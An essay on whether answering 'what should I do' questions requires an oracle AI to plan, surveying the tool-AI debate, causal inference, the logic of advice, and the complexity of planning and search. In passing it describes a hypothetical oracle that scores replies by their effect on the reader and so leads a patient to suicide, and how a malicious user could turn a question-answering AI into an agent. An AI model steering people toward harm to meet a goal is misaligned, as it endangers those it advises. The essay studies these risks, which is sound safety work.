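# Asking an oracle AI what to do: does answering require planning?

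## Oracle AI and the dispute over asking it for advice

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A patient could ask it "What happens if I take this drug?", which gives an action and asks for the outcome, or "How do I get rid of this disease?", which gives a desired outcome and asks for an action that would achieve it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the second question is more dangerous to ask.

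Many of them think the two questions are much alike. Either way the system returns text, and nothing happens until the patient, perhaps after consulting a doctor, acts on it. Others think that answering the disease question takes a different kind of work. A sick person could do thousands of things, most of them useless and some fatal, and a system that reliably returns one that works must have chosen it for its consequences. On this view, an oracle that answers the disease question well is already doing most of what worries people about an AI that acts on its own.

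### The terms

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, meant to bring about an outcome. A recipe is a sequence of actions, and "take a second tablet if the fever comes back" is a rule. A predictor takes a situation and an action and returns the likely outcome. An online mortgage calculator, for example, takes a debt and a monthly payment and returns the year the debt will be paid off. A planner takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. The route-finder in a phone, for example, takes a starting point and a destination and returns a list of turns.

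An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. A plumber fixing a leak is an agent, and so is a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger. An actuator is any channel through which a system changes the world, such as the taxi's steering motor, a robot arm, a network connection or a bank account. If an engineer connects the phone's route-finder to a car's steering motor and adds cameras so that the car can correct its course, the result is an agent, although the part that chooses the route has not changed.

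An oracle's answers change what people do, so describing it as an agent without actuators means that it has none apart from its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of things it can do. Its example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An oracle is closer to the many people with the syndrome who can in fact move their eyes, some of whom have dictated letters that way.

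### How the dispute developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People often proposed to him building an AI that only answers questions, which they said would not need goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to work out which information to gather, how to condense it, and which answer to choose from an enormous number of possible responses. He thought people miss this because answering feels effortless. Someone who answers "what time is it?" with "7:30" notices no goal, although the reply depends on a watch they bought on purpose and a brain that evolved over a very long time. Yudkowsky did not deny that somebody could build an oracle, but he disputed that restricting an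 AI to answering questions made the job easy.

If that argument is sound, it applies to every question, and the drug question needs goals as much as the disease question does. It also uses "goal" in a thin sense. Returning the correct answer out of many possible ones means hitting a narrow target, but a pocket calculator does that too, and nobody thinks it steers anything beyond its own display. The narrower worry about advice appears in readers' comments on the essay. One reader expected the earliest oracles to be forecasters, which take in past data and predict what comes next, and pointed out that putting a what-to-do question to such a machine is not trivial. Another imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that would work. A third wrote that an oracle "has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice".

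In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the usual definition of an oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Their definition limits what the system may do but not what people may ask it, so it allows both of the patient's questions.

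In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a case for worrying less about AI advice. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick the driver because it is not trying to increase any overall quantity in the world.

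Karnofsky then generalized from the example. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports the calculation in a form that a person can use, including the likely intermediate effects and other options that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can write it separately from the calculation. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than one in "agent mode". He also thought that people should expect AI to arrive in that form, since practically all existing software could run that way. He suggested more tentatively that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before doing any of them.

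Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile AI that people tried to control by keeping it in a box or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no wants. But under Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a tool that only displays its results is an oracle. Karnofsky's distinction therefore depends on what happens inside the system before the answer appears. By his own account, the tool plans at that stage, because it calculates which action would maximize some measure. He said that planning is harmless when the output goes to a screen, not that good advice could do without it.

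Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accordingly renamed the tool AI a "planning Oracle". He allowed that it might be the right design but disputed that it was a simple one. He argued that a planning oracle would resemble an agent internally much more than their outward behavior suggests, since both need a model of the world, a way to find good actions without checking every possible one, and some representation of what the user wants. A designer still has to translate the English instruction "Just make suggestions" into mathematics that has the intended effect.

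His example, which he took from a reader with the username Viliam_Bur, is the patient's question with cost added: "How should I get rid of my disease most cheaply?" The system replies that the patient will unavoidably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

The example works only for a system that scores its replies by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool would score the treatments and then print the best one, and showing a treatment to a patient would not change its score. But Yudkowsky does give a reason to expect this separation between scoring and printing to break down. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions, which no human can read. Users of a powerful planner would soon tire of accepting answers they could not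 understand and would ask the designers to make it prefer plans that people understand. The score would then depend on the reader's state of mind, and a system that selects for effects on the reader's mind can select for bad ones. How likely this is depends on how the designers make the change, which neither man could settle in 2012.

The question came up again in September 2021, in a written dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked about a system that makes better plans than any human and "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system chooses which plans to show people. If a superintelligent system designs microscopic machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. He attributed the danger to "the structure of planning".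 Ngo still saw a difference between a system that writes a plan for whatever situation a user describes and a system that is trying to change the situation it is in. Yudkowsky agreed that a planner that dealt only with hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, but added that a user could give it the real world as the hypothetical situation.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues accept that agency is the source of the danger and propose building an AI without it, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates how probable an answer is. But they also describe how a malicious user could turn this system into an agent by asking it what one should do to achieve some goal and continually giving it the observations that follow from each action. Much of the present disagreement is about how far the question alone, without the feedback, goes toward making the system an agent.

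### What hangs on it

The argument against asking an oracle for advice is roughly that giving reliable advice requires planning. For almost any goal worth asking about, only a tiny fraction of the actions someone could describe would achieve it. An oracle that recommends a good action once may have been lucky, or may have repeated something from a textbook. An oracle that does so reliably, for many different goals and in circumstances no textbook covers, must be able to tell which actions would work and choose on that basis. Choosing actions by their expected results is planning towards a goal. On this view, a reliable adviser is an agent that lacks only actuators, and people act as its actuators when they follow its advice.

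If this is right, preventing a system from acting does not solve the harder half of the safety problem. Developers would have to specify an adviser's goals as carefully as a robot's, so that a request to "get rid of the disease" is understood to require that the patient survive. Safety would depend on the kind of question as well as the kind of output, and a cautious operator might permit the drug question but refuse the disease question. Building an excellent adviser would also require building an excellent planner, which anyone with access could then connect to a laboratory or a bank account.

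If excellent advice does not require planning, restricting an AI to answering questions does much of what supporters of the restriction hoped. The system could work more like a well-indexed library than a strategist. The patient's decision whether to follow its advice would then be a real check, because the system would not have chosen the advice for its effects.

Some people accept that an oracle must plan to give advice but deny that this makes it an agent in any frightening sense. Google Maps, for example, searches for a route to a destination, and people don't find it alarming. Karnofsky held a position of this sort in 2012. One could also doubt that good advice requires any planning when someone asks for it. A doctor who has seen a thousand cases of strep throat prescribes penicillin without weighing the alternatives, because medical research compared them long ago. The doctor may be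 an exception to the argument or an instance of it in which the planning happened earlier, and it is much harder to tell which than it first appears.

Today's leading AI models are not oracles. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, describes a single system that does online research, drafts summaries, fills in forms, organizes calendars and installs software. Its example tasks include a search for a pediatrician. A patient can therefore ask one model how to treat a disease and have it start on the arrangements, so it is less useful to ask whether the whole system is an oracle or an agent. The open question is which part does the planning when a person asks for advice: the trained network, the text the model writes before its answer, or the software that connects its steps.

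## Two kinds of question: what will happen, and what to do

Let f(a) be the outcome of taking action a in the patient's situation, and let U be a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that meet the goal better. In a descriptive question, such as "What happens if I take this drug?", the patient specifies a and wants to know f(a). In a prescriptive question, the patient specifies U and wants an a that makes U(f(a)) high. For "How do I get rid of this disease?", U is 1 for outcomes in which the disease is gone and 0 for the rest, and any treatment that scores 1 is an answer.

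Outcomes are rarely certain, so f(a) is usually a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the natural score for an action is the average of U weighted by those probabilities. A "high" score can mean one that is high enough or the highest possible. If someone asks how to reach the station by eight, any route that gets there in time will do, but if they ask for the quickest route, the answer also implies that no other route is quicker.

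Galhotra, Gilad and colleagues (2022) describe HypeR, a database system that answers both kinds of question, as "what-if" and "how-to" queries. An analyst with a table of products and reviews might ask what would happen to the average rating of Asus laptops if their prices rose by 10%, or how to change the prices to make the average rating as high as possible. In HypeR, the answer to a how-to query is the permitted change with the best what-if result. The program reports the change ("raise the price by 10%, leave the color alone") but not the rating that would follow. So someone who knew U, and f(a) for every permitted action, could answer the prescriptive question just by comparing, though this may be hopelessly slow if there are many actions.

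### What an action causes, and what usually goes with it

A descriptive question is about what results from doing something, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill, and its doctors have mostly given a certain drug to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) | 20 of 100 recovered (20%) |
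| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) | 340 of 500 recovered (68%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often than patients who did not, 58% against 68%, because most of them were sicker to begin with. The drug helped both the severe and the mild cases. If all 1,000 patients had taken it, 250 of the severe cases and 450 of the mild ones would have recovered, which is 70%. If nobody had taken it, the figures would have been 100 and 400, or 50%. A patient who read "What happens if I take this drug?" as a question about people who take it would leave it alone, but on the causal reading the patient should take it.

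In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the 58% is P(recovery | drug), the share who recovered among people who happened to take the drug, and the 70% is P(recovery | do(drug)), the share who would recover if someone gave it to everybody. The 70% calculation assumes that only severity influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' recovery. If the doctors had also favored younger patients, the calculation would have to separate patients by age as well. The records alone do not show which factors influenced both, so a causal answer depends on some assumption about how the records came about.

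HypeR treats every hypothetical change as a do() intervention. Galhotra and colleagues tested this approach on a million artificial records of bank customers, for which they knew the true causes. A rival method that ignored the causal structure wrongly predicted that raising customers' account status would give most of them good credit, because status and good credit are correlated in the data. HypeR's estimates were within 5% of the true values.

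Confusing the two readings does more damage in a prescriptive question. The answer to a descriptive question about one action is affected only by the error in predicting that action's outcome. A search for the best of many actions tends to select those whose outcomes are most overestimated. For example, people who never go to a hospital live longer than people who are often in one, so an adviser that relied on association could tell someone who wants a long life to stay away from hospitals.

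An oracle trained on historical data could learn either reading. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that different learned policies can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on new questions. For instance, one policy might predict what happens in the real world while another predicts what happens in a hypothetical one.

### What the asker leaves out

An analyst who writes a how-to query for HypeR has to spell out what she wants. In one example, she allows changes to the price and color of Asus laptops but not the brand, keeps the price between $500 and $800 and within $400 of the original, and names the quantity to maximize and the products over which to average it. People who ask for advice in ordinary language specify almost none of this. HypeR estimated from Amazon data that cheaper laptops would get better ratings, so without a price floor, the best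 answer to "How do I raise my ratings?" could well be to cut the price to zero.

Suppose a woman with a painful knee asks, "How do I get rid of this pain?" Her three possible treatments have these invented prospects.

| | Free of pain after a month | Free of pain after two years | Serious complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 70% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Exercise program | 15% | 55% | none |
| Surgery | 5% | 75% | 2% |

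If she has a wedding to dance at next month, she should have the injection. If she is thinking of how she will be in two years, surgery looks best, unless she won't accept more than a 1% chance of a serious complication, or she looks after a small child and can't spend weeks on crutches. In either of those cases, she should choose the exercise program.

She might instead trade the risk against the benefit, and then the answer depends on how she scores them. If she gives a pain-free knee after two years a score of 1 and a serious complication a score of −c, surgery scores 0.75 − 0.02c on average and exercise scores 0.55. She should therefore choose exercise if c is above 10, meaning she thinks a complication is more than ten times as bad as a pain-free knee is good.

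All of this assumes that the three treatments are the only options. Suppose that she runs marathons, and that giving them up would end the pain within a month in 85% of cases, permanently and with no complications. That beats all three treatments at both dates. Whether it counts as an option depends on why she wants her knee fixed, which she hasn't said. The deadly advice in Yudkowsky's disease example had a similar cause, as nobody had said that the patient should survive.

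Descriptive questions have gaps too. "What happens if I have the surgery?" doesn't specify a date or which effects matter. But an oracle can give a longer answer, such as the whole surgery row of the table, and let the woman pick out what concerns her. An answer to the prescriptive question names only one row, so if the oracle has guessed wrong about her wedding or her marathons, she can't tell from the answer "surgery".

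A good human adviser asks about these things first. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the advice its author hoped an AI would give in high-stakes situations with the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The author often hoped the AI would ask whether the person should consider more options or consult more people, but the models often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as posed.

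### Whether advice is a statement of fact

A full answer to a prescriptive question has the form "if you want X, you ought to do A". Immanuel Kant called such sentences hypothetical imperatives. He contrasted them with categorical imperatives, such as the duty not to lie, which he thought bind people whatever they want. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions, since each serves its purpose. An oracle's advice can be excellent in this sense no matter how bad the goal is.

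The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright asked whether such sentences describe anything. In *On Norms In General*, the first chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he compared two sentences about heating. He thought "If the house is to be made habitable it ought to be heated" is purely descriptive. It means that the house won't be habitable unless someone heats it, which is true or false whether or not anybody wants to live there. He called a statement that one thing is a necessary condition of another "anankastic", from the Greek word for necessity. He called "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it" a technical norm, and judged it neither descriptive nor prescriptive.

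Von Wright used "prescriptive" more narrowly than it is used in "prescriptive question". He reserved it for commands and permissions that an authority gives to people under it, such as traffic laws and military orders. An oracle has no authority over a patient, so in his terms its advice consists of technical norms.

He never settled in that book how technical norms relate to truth. In a later chapter, *Norms Language and Truth*, he wrote that the advice about the hut is not the same as the fact about heating, even combined with the fact that someone wants a habitable hut. The advice's relation to truth, he wrote, was "not clear to me". Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, report that another Finnish philosopher, Ilkka Niiniluoto, declared the technical norm true whenever the fact about heating is true, without explaining how he resolved this doubt.

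Zwart and colleagues tried to do better with a logic of actions, which change the world from one state to another. Their basic idea is that if every path from the present state to one with a habitable hut includes heating the hut, then anyone obliged to make it habitable is obliged to heat it. They also mention that Niiniluoto allowed for weaker connections, in which the action is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the goal, or only makes success probable. Most useful advice is of these weaker sorts. For example, penicillin is a good treatment for strep throat but not the only one.

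Linguists studied the problem using a sentence about the New York subway: "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." Sæbø (2001), in *Necessary Conditions in a Natural Language*, observed that it seems to mean the same as "If you do not take the A train, you cannot go to Harlem", which doesn't mention wanting. The traveler's wish seems only to determine which fact about the trains is relevant.

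Von Fintel and Iatridou (2006), in *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*, explain the difference between "have to" and "ought to". Suppose a traveler can get to Harlem on the A train or the C train, and a footballer she would love to meet is on the C train. She ought to take the C train, but she doesn't have to, because the A train goes there too. On their account, "have to" means that she takes the C train in every possible case in which she gets to Harlem, while "ought to" means that she takes it in the best of those cases, as ranked by her other wishes. U is a way of writing down such a ranking.

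Their examples also show that a true answer can be useless. If the baseball pitcher Pedro Martinez is on one of the trains, "To go to Harlem, you can kiss Pedro Martinez" is bad advice. But von Fintel and Iatridou argue that it is not false, since kissing him doesn't stop anyone from reaching Harlem. "To go to Harlem, you have to breathe" is true but just as odd to tell a traveler. An oracle restricted to true statements could therefore still give very bad advice.

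Linguists still disagree about how the subway sentence gets its meaning from its words. Condoravdi and Lauer (2016), in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals*, argue that its apparent oddities also appear in a wider range of "if" sentences. Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery*, replies that Condoravdi and Lauer have no general solution for people whose goals conflict. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) offers a newer explanation. All three papers start from the observation that the sentence seems to be about ways of reaching Harlem, and this observation is what matters for oracles.

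If that observation is right, descriptive and prescriptive questions are both about f once the asker has fixed the options and the scoring. "The A train goes to Harlem" is a claim about one action, "you have to take the A train" is a claim about every action that gets you there, and "you ought to take it" also compares those actions. The questions differ in the work needed to answer them, and the difference can be enormous.

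A prescriptive question does require more than a predictive one when the asker has not fixed the scoring, because no fact about trains or knees determines what she cares about. In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) sorted oracles into Advisors, Question-Answerers and Predictors, and argued that many proposals for them were either unsafe or "FAI-complete", meaning as difficult as safely building an AI that shares human values. The encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* applies the label "FAI-complete" to the Advisor, defined as a system that tells us what we ought to do. The label suits a question that leaves all of U to the machine, but the woman with the knee could supply most of U herself in a few sentences.

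She could also accept the answer without acting on it. Dunaway and Silk note in *Whither Anankastics?* that people can accept that "if you want sugar in your soup, you ought to ask the waiter" and that a friend wants sugar, yet resist the conclusion that the friend ought to ask the waiter, because the friend might be diabetic. A prescriptive answer describes what would serve a goal, and whether to pursue that goal is a separate question.

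### Borderline questions

The *Oracle AI* entry warns that a Question-Answerer can be hard to tell from an Advisor, and the wording of a question is little help. Von Wright noted that "You will be leaving the room" can be a prediction or an order, and concluded that nobody can ever tell from the words alone whether a sentence expresses a norm. Sæbø took a similar pair from the philosopher Richard Hare. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" recommends a way to get sugar. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should get tested for diabetes" has the same grammar but treats the craving as a symptom. The question "What should I expect if I take this drug?" also contains "should" but is purely descriptive.

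A better test is whether the asker has left an action to be chosen and given some standard for choosing it. This adapts a distinction that a commenter drew in the forum thread *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape*, between systems that only make predictions and systems that also "consider free variables subject to some optimization criteria".

"Which of these three options is best?" is barely prescriptive, though it does leave the action open. If the woman with the knee says how she scores the outcomes, the oracle needs only to make three predictions and compare them, and she could do the comparing herself. She has already come up with options worth comparing, which is usually the hardest part. "Should I take this drug?" names a single action, but "should" brings in the alternative of not taking it, so there are only two options to score.

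"What would an expert do here?" is a descriptive question. An answer is correct if it matches what the expert would do, even if the expert would make a mistake. If the expert is a surgeon, the correct answer might be surgery because surgeons often recommend it. But the expert would choose the action for its expected results, so the asker can also use the answer as advice. That advice depends on which options the expert would consider and how the expert would evaluate them. How much planning an oracle must do to predict someone else's plan is a separate question.

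"Does any plan exist?" belongs with the prescriptive questions, although it looks factual and has a one-word answer, because it fixes a goal and leaves the action open. Answering "yes" usually means having found a plan or knowing that someone else has, and answering "no" is a claim about every available action. "Do I have to take the A train?" is a question of this type because it is equivalent to "Is there any way to reach Harlem without the A train?"

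A short answer does limit what the asker gets. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI safety, mentions a machine that could safely tell people whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and adds that nobody sees how to use it to save the world. An asker who is allowed more questions can get more. Asking "Does any plan exist that starts with surgery?", and then the same question about each next step, would eventually recover the whole plan from one-word answers.

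"Why did my plan fail?" is a prescriptive question, even though it is about the past. When a cake doesn't rise, a complete causal account would include the old baking powder, the weight of the flour and the pull of gravity. But the baker wants to know what she could have done differently, preferably something small, to make the cake rise. "Was it the baking powder?" is descriptive, because she has already picked out the change and is asking only what would have happened with a fresh tin.

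## Getting plans out of predictions, and what the search costs

In May 2011, a year before he published his criticism of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky wrote a short program that answers questions about what to do by predicting the outcome of every action and comparing the outcomes. He sent it to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who thought more highly of the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later made their emails public. Yudkowsky quoted the program in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and directed much of his argument against it.

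### A predictor and a loop

Karnofsky's program does the following:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a scoring rule.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed body of data.
4. Score the predicted outcome with the rule.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, remember this action and its score instead. Return to step 2 until the list runs out.
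6. Report the remembered action.

In the notation used earlier, step 1 produces U, step 3 computes f(a), and the program reports the action with the highest U(f(a)). Suppose the woman with the painful knee thinks a serious complication is five times as bad as a pain-free knee after two years is good. The program scores the injection at 0.195, then exercise at 0.55, then surgery at 0.65, keeping the best option so far, and reports surgery.

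Five days earlier, Karnofsky had sent Tallinn a two-line program that predicted the outcome of a hypothetical action and printed the prediction. That program is a predictor, and the longer one is a planner that uses the same predictor at step 3. The user could do the other steps by hand, except for step 1, which has to work out what the user wants. An oracle that answers only "What happens if I do A?" therefore lets anyone plan, as long as the list of actions is short.

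Karnofsky thought only step 3 had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn said step 3 was the part that worried him. Neither said much about step 2, which assumes that somebody has a list of all possible actions and the time to go through it.

### Ten billion codes

Suppose a lock has ten wheels of ten digits each, and only one of the ten billion possible codes opens it. Its owner has forgotten the code, but she can ask an oracle whether a given code will open the lock, and it always answers correctly. She will need about five billion questions on average, which would take nearly 160 years at one question a second. The oracle saves her from turning the wheels, but she still has to search through the codes.

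Suppose the oracle also answers "Does an opening code begin with these digits?" She asks about 0, then 1, and so on. If the oracle says no nine times, the remaining digit must be right, so she needs at most nine questions per wheel and 90 for the whole lock. She needs 54 on average. If she instead asks whether the code is below 5,000,000,000 and keeps halving the range, she needs at most 34.

Both kinds of question have factual yes/no answers, and neither contains the word "should". Trying a particular code once shows whether it opens the lock. But "Does an opening code begin with 4?" covers a billion codes, and "no" is correct only if every one of them fails. An oracle that answers such questions reliably must have tried the codes or learned the right one some other way, perhaps from the manufacturer's records. By asking the 90 questions, the owner only copies out a code that someone or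 something has already found.

A badly made lock makes this easier, because a wheel may loosen slightly when it reaches the right digit. A thief can then set the wheels one at a time, in at most 90 tries and without an oracle. How much search planning takes depends largely on whether a problem provides similar feedback on unfinished plans.

### From yes or no to a whole solution

Computer scientists have studied the lock owner's trick in a problem called satisfiability. It asks whether someone can set a list of true/false variables so that every one of a list of conditions holds. Princeton University's *COS226 Precept 11* (2025), a class handout, has a small example with four variables and three conditions. It works just as well as a problem about whom to invite to dinner:

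- At least one of Ann, Bob and Cara must come.
- Ann and Cara cannot both come.
- If Bob comes, at least one of Ann, Cara and Dan must come too.

Suppose the host has an oracle that says only whether an acceptable guest list exists. Hadzilacos (2025) explains how to get the list itself from such an oracle in the lecture notes *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*. The host first asks whether there is any acceptable list, and the answer is yes. He then asks whether there is one without Ann, and whether there is one without Ann or Bob. Both answers are yes, so he leaves them out. When he asks whether there is one without Ann, Bob or Cara, the answer is no, so Cara has to come. Finally, he asks whether there is one with Cara but none of the others. The answer is yes, so his list is Cara alone. A list of Bob and Dan would also have been acceptable, but the method finds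 only one solution.

With four guests, the host could have checked all 16 lists himself. With 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ lists, but the method still takes only 101 questions. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns the problem of finding a solution into a series of questions about whether one exists.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete", and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Hadzilacos states that every NP-complete problem has a search-to-decision reduction. So if finding solutions to such a problem is hard, reliably saying whether one exists must also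 be hard, and an oracle can't avoid that difficulty by answering only yes or no.

Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, wrote in late November 2026 that nobody had settled this question, known as P versus NP. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture. Researchers had long considered that version a "warmup" for the main one, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

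Learning from an oracle that a solution exists may not reveal the solution, but answers to questions that narrow the possibilities step by step will. Hadzilacos's example is factoring. A computer can quickly tell whether a large number is the product of two smaller ones by testing for a property that only prime numbers have, without finding a factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography depends on that. But someone who could get reliable answers to questions like "Does this number have a factor between 2 and a million?" could keep halving the range until only one factor was left.

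### Checking a plan and finding one

Unlike the guest list, most plans have an order. The standard simple model of planning comes from STRIPS, a program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute described in 1971. A problem in this model has a finite set of conditions that are each true or false, a list of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true or false.

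Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, uses an example with three blocks. Block C is on top of A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. A correct plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. To check it, a computer simulates the moves in order, confirms that each is possible, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. The work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

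Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder. Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. A PSPACE problem is one that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these and are at least as hard as satisfiability. The result holds even though the model leaves out most of what makes real planning difficult. In it, the planner knows the starting state and every action exactly, and the actions never go wrong.

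Even checking a plan is easy only if the plan is short. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Moving 30 discs from one peg to another in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more than a billion moves. It is still unknown whether plans ever have to be exponentially long when every action has one precondition and one effect. For such problems with six conditions, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) found in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the shortest plan never has more than 39 actions. Confirming this took a computer about two weeks.

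These worst-case results mean that, if the usual assumptions about these classes are right, no method solves every planning problem quickly as the problems grow. Particular problems can still be easy. Bylander points out that block-stacking problems can be solved simply by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan for an arbitrary number of blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, so the difficulty depends on whether the asker wants any plan that works or the shortest one.

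Bylander also cites research suggesting that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and his own finding that most STRIPS problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Nobody knows how well those assumptions fit the questions people would ask an oracle. But a planner that fails only on rare, contrived problems could still give extremely useful or extremely dangerous advice.

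### Searching a map without trying every route

Phones find routes quickly because a map, like the badly made lock, gives information about unfinished plans. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were designing Google Maps, he would start with A*, a standard search method. A* scores each town it reaches by adding the distance driven so far to an estimate of the distance left. It always continues from the town with the lowest score, and it stops when the destination has the lowest score.

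Suppose a driver wants to reach a city 92 km away in a straight line. One road runs 30 km to Alder, then another 30 km to Birch, then 40 km to the city, for a total of 100 km. Another runs 70 km to Cedar, then 35 km to the city, for a total of 105 km. A third leads away from the city to Dale. The estimate of the distance left is the straight-line distance, which is never longer than the road.

| Town | Driven so far | Straight line to the city | A* score | Score with the estimate doubled |
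|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 km | 66 km | 96 | 162 |
| Birch | 60 km | 38 km | 98 | 136 |
| Cedar | 70 km | 32 km | 102 | 134 |
| Dale | 30 km | 120 km | 150 | 270 |

From the start, A* reaches Alder, Cedar and Dale. It continues from Alder, which has the lowest score, and reaches Birch. Birch now has the lowest score, so A* continues from there and reaches the city at 100 km. It can then stop without searching beyond Cedar or Dale, because any route through Cedar is at least 102 km and any route through Dale is at least 150 km. As long as the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route.

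Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number greater than 1, which favors towns that seem close to the destination. If the estimate is doubled, Cedar has the lowest of the three opening scores, and the method goes through it to the city without trying Birch. It does less work but returns the 105 km route. The method now guarantees only that the route is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

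Both methods had exact lengths for every road they examined and the same goal of minimizing distance, but they gave different advice. Yudkowsky argued from this that a planner's answer to any hard problem depends on which options its search method finds easily, as well as on what the user asked for. This makes the advice harder to vouch for, because even a perfect predictor and a perfectly stated goal do not determine it.

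### Rubik's Cube

Yudkowsky's main example was Rubik's Cube. A short program can predict exactly where any sequence of twists leads. But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and nobody found the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes until the 1990s.

In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) solved ten Rubik's Cubes in 16 to 18 moves each. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ sequences of 18 moves, excluding obviously redundant ones such as those that twist the same face twice in a row. Korf's computer generated about 700,000 positions a second, so trying them all would have taken roughly 11 million years.

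He used a relative of A* that needs much less memory, along with a good estimate of the number of moves left. For the estimate, his computer first spent about an hour building three tables. One listed the exact number of moves needed to fix just the eight corner pieces from every possible scramble, and the other two did the same for groups of six edge pieces. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving any part of it, so the largest of the three numbers never overestimates the moves left. The program could therefore abandon a sequence as soon as this number was too high for it to finish within the move limit. For the hardest of the ten cubes, the program searched about a trillion positions, which took 17 days.

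Korf conjectured that a table ten times larger would cut the search to about a tenth, and Grumser (2022) found that this still held with nearly a terabyte of tables. A planner can thus do some of its work before anyone asks a question, and training a neural network might do the same on a much larger scale.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet compute the shortest solution to every Rubik's Cube position. This is true of all 43 quintillion positions taken together, but misleading about any single one. Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) reported in *God's Number is 20* that a good desktop computer could find the shortest solution to a random position about once every three seconds. It could find a solution of 20 moves or fewer, not necessarily the shortest, for 3,900 positions a second, about ten thousand times the rate. They also proved that no position needs more than 20 moves,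 using about 35 years of computer time that Google donated.

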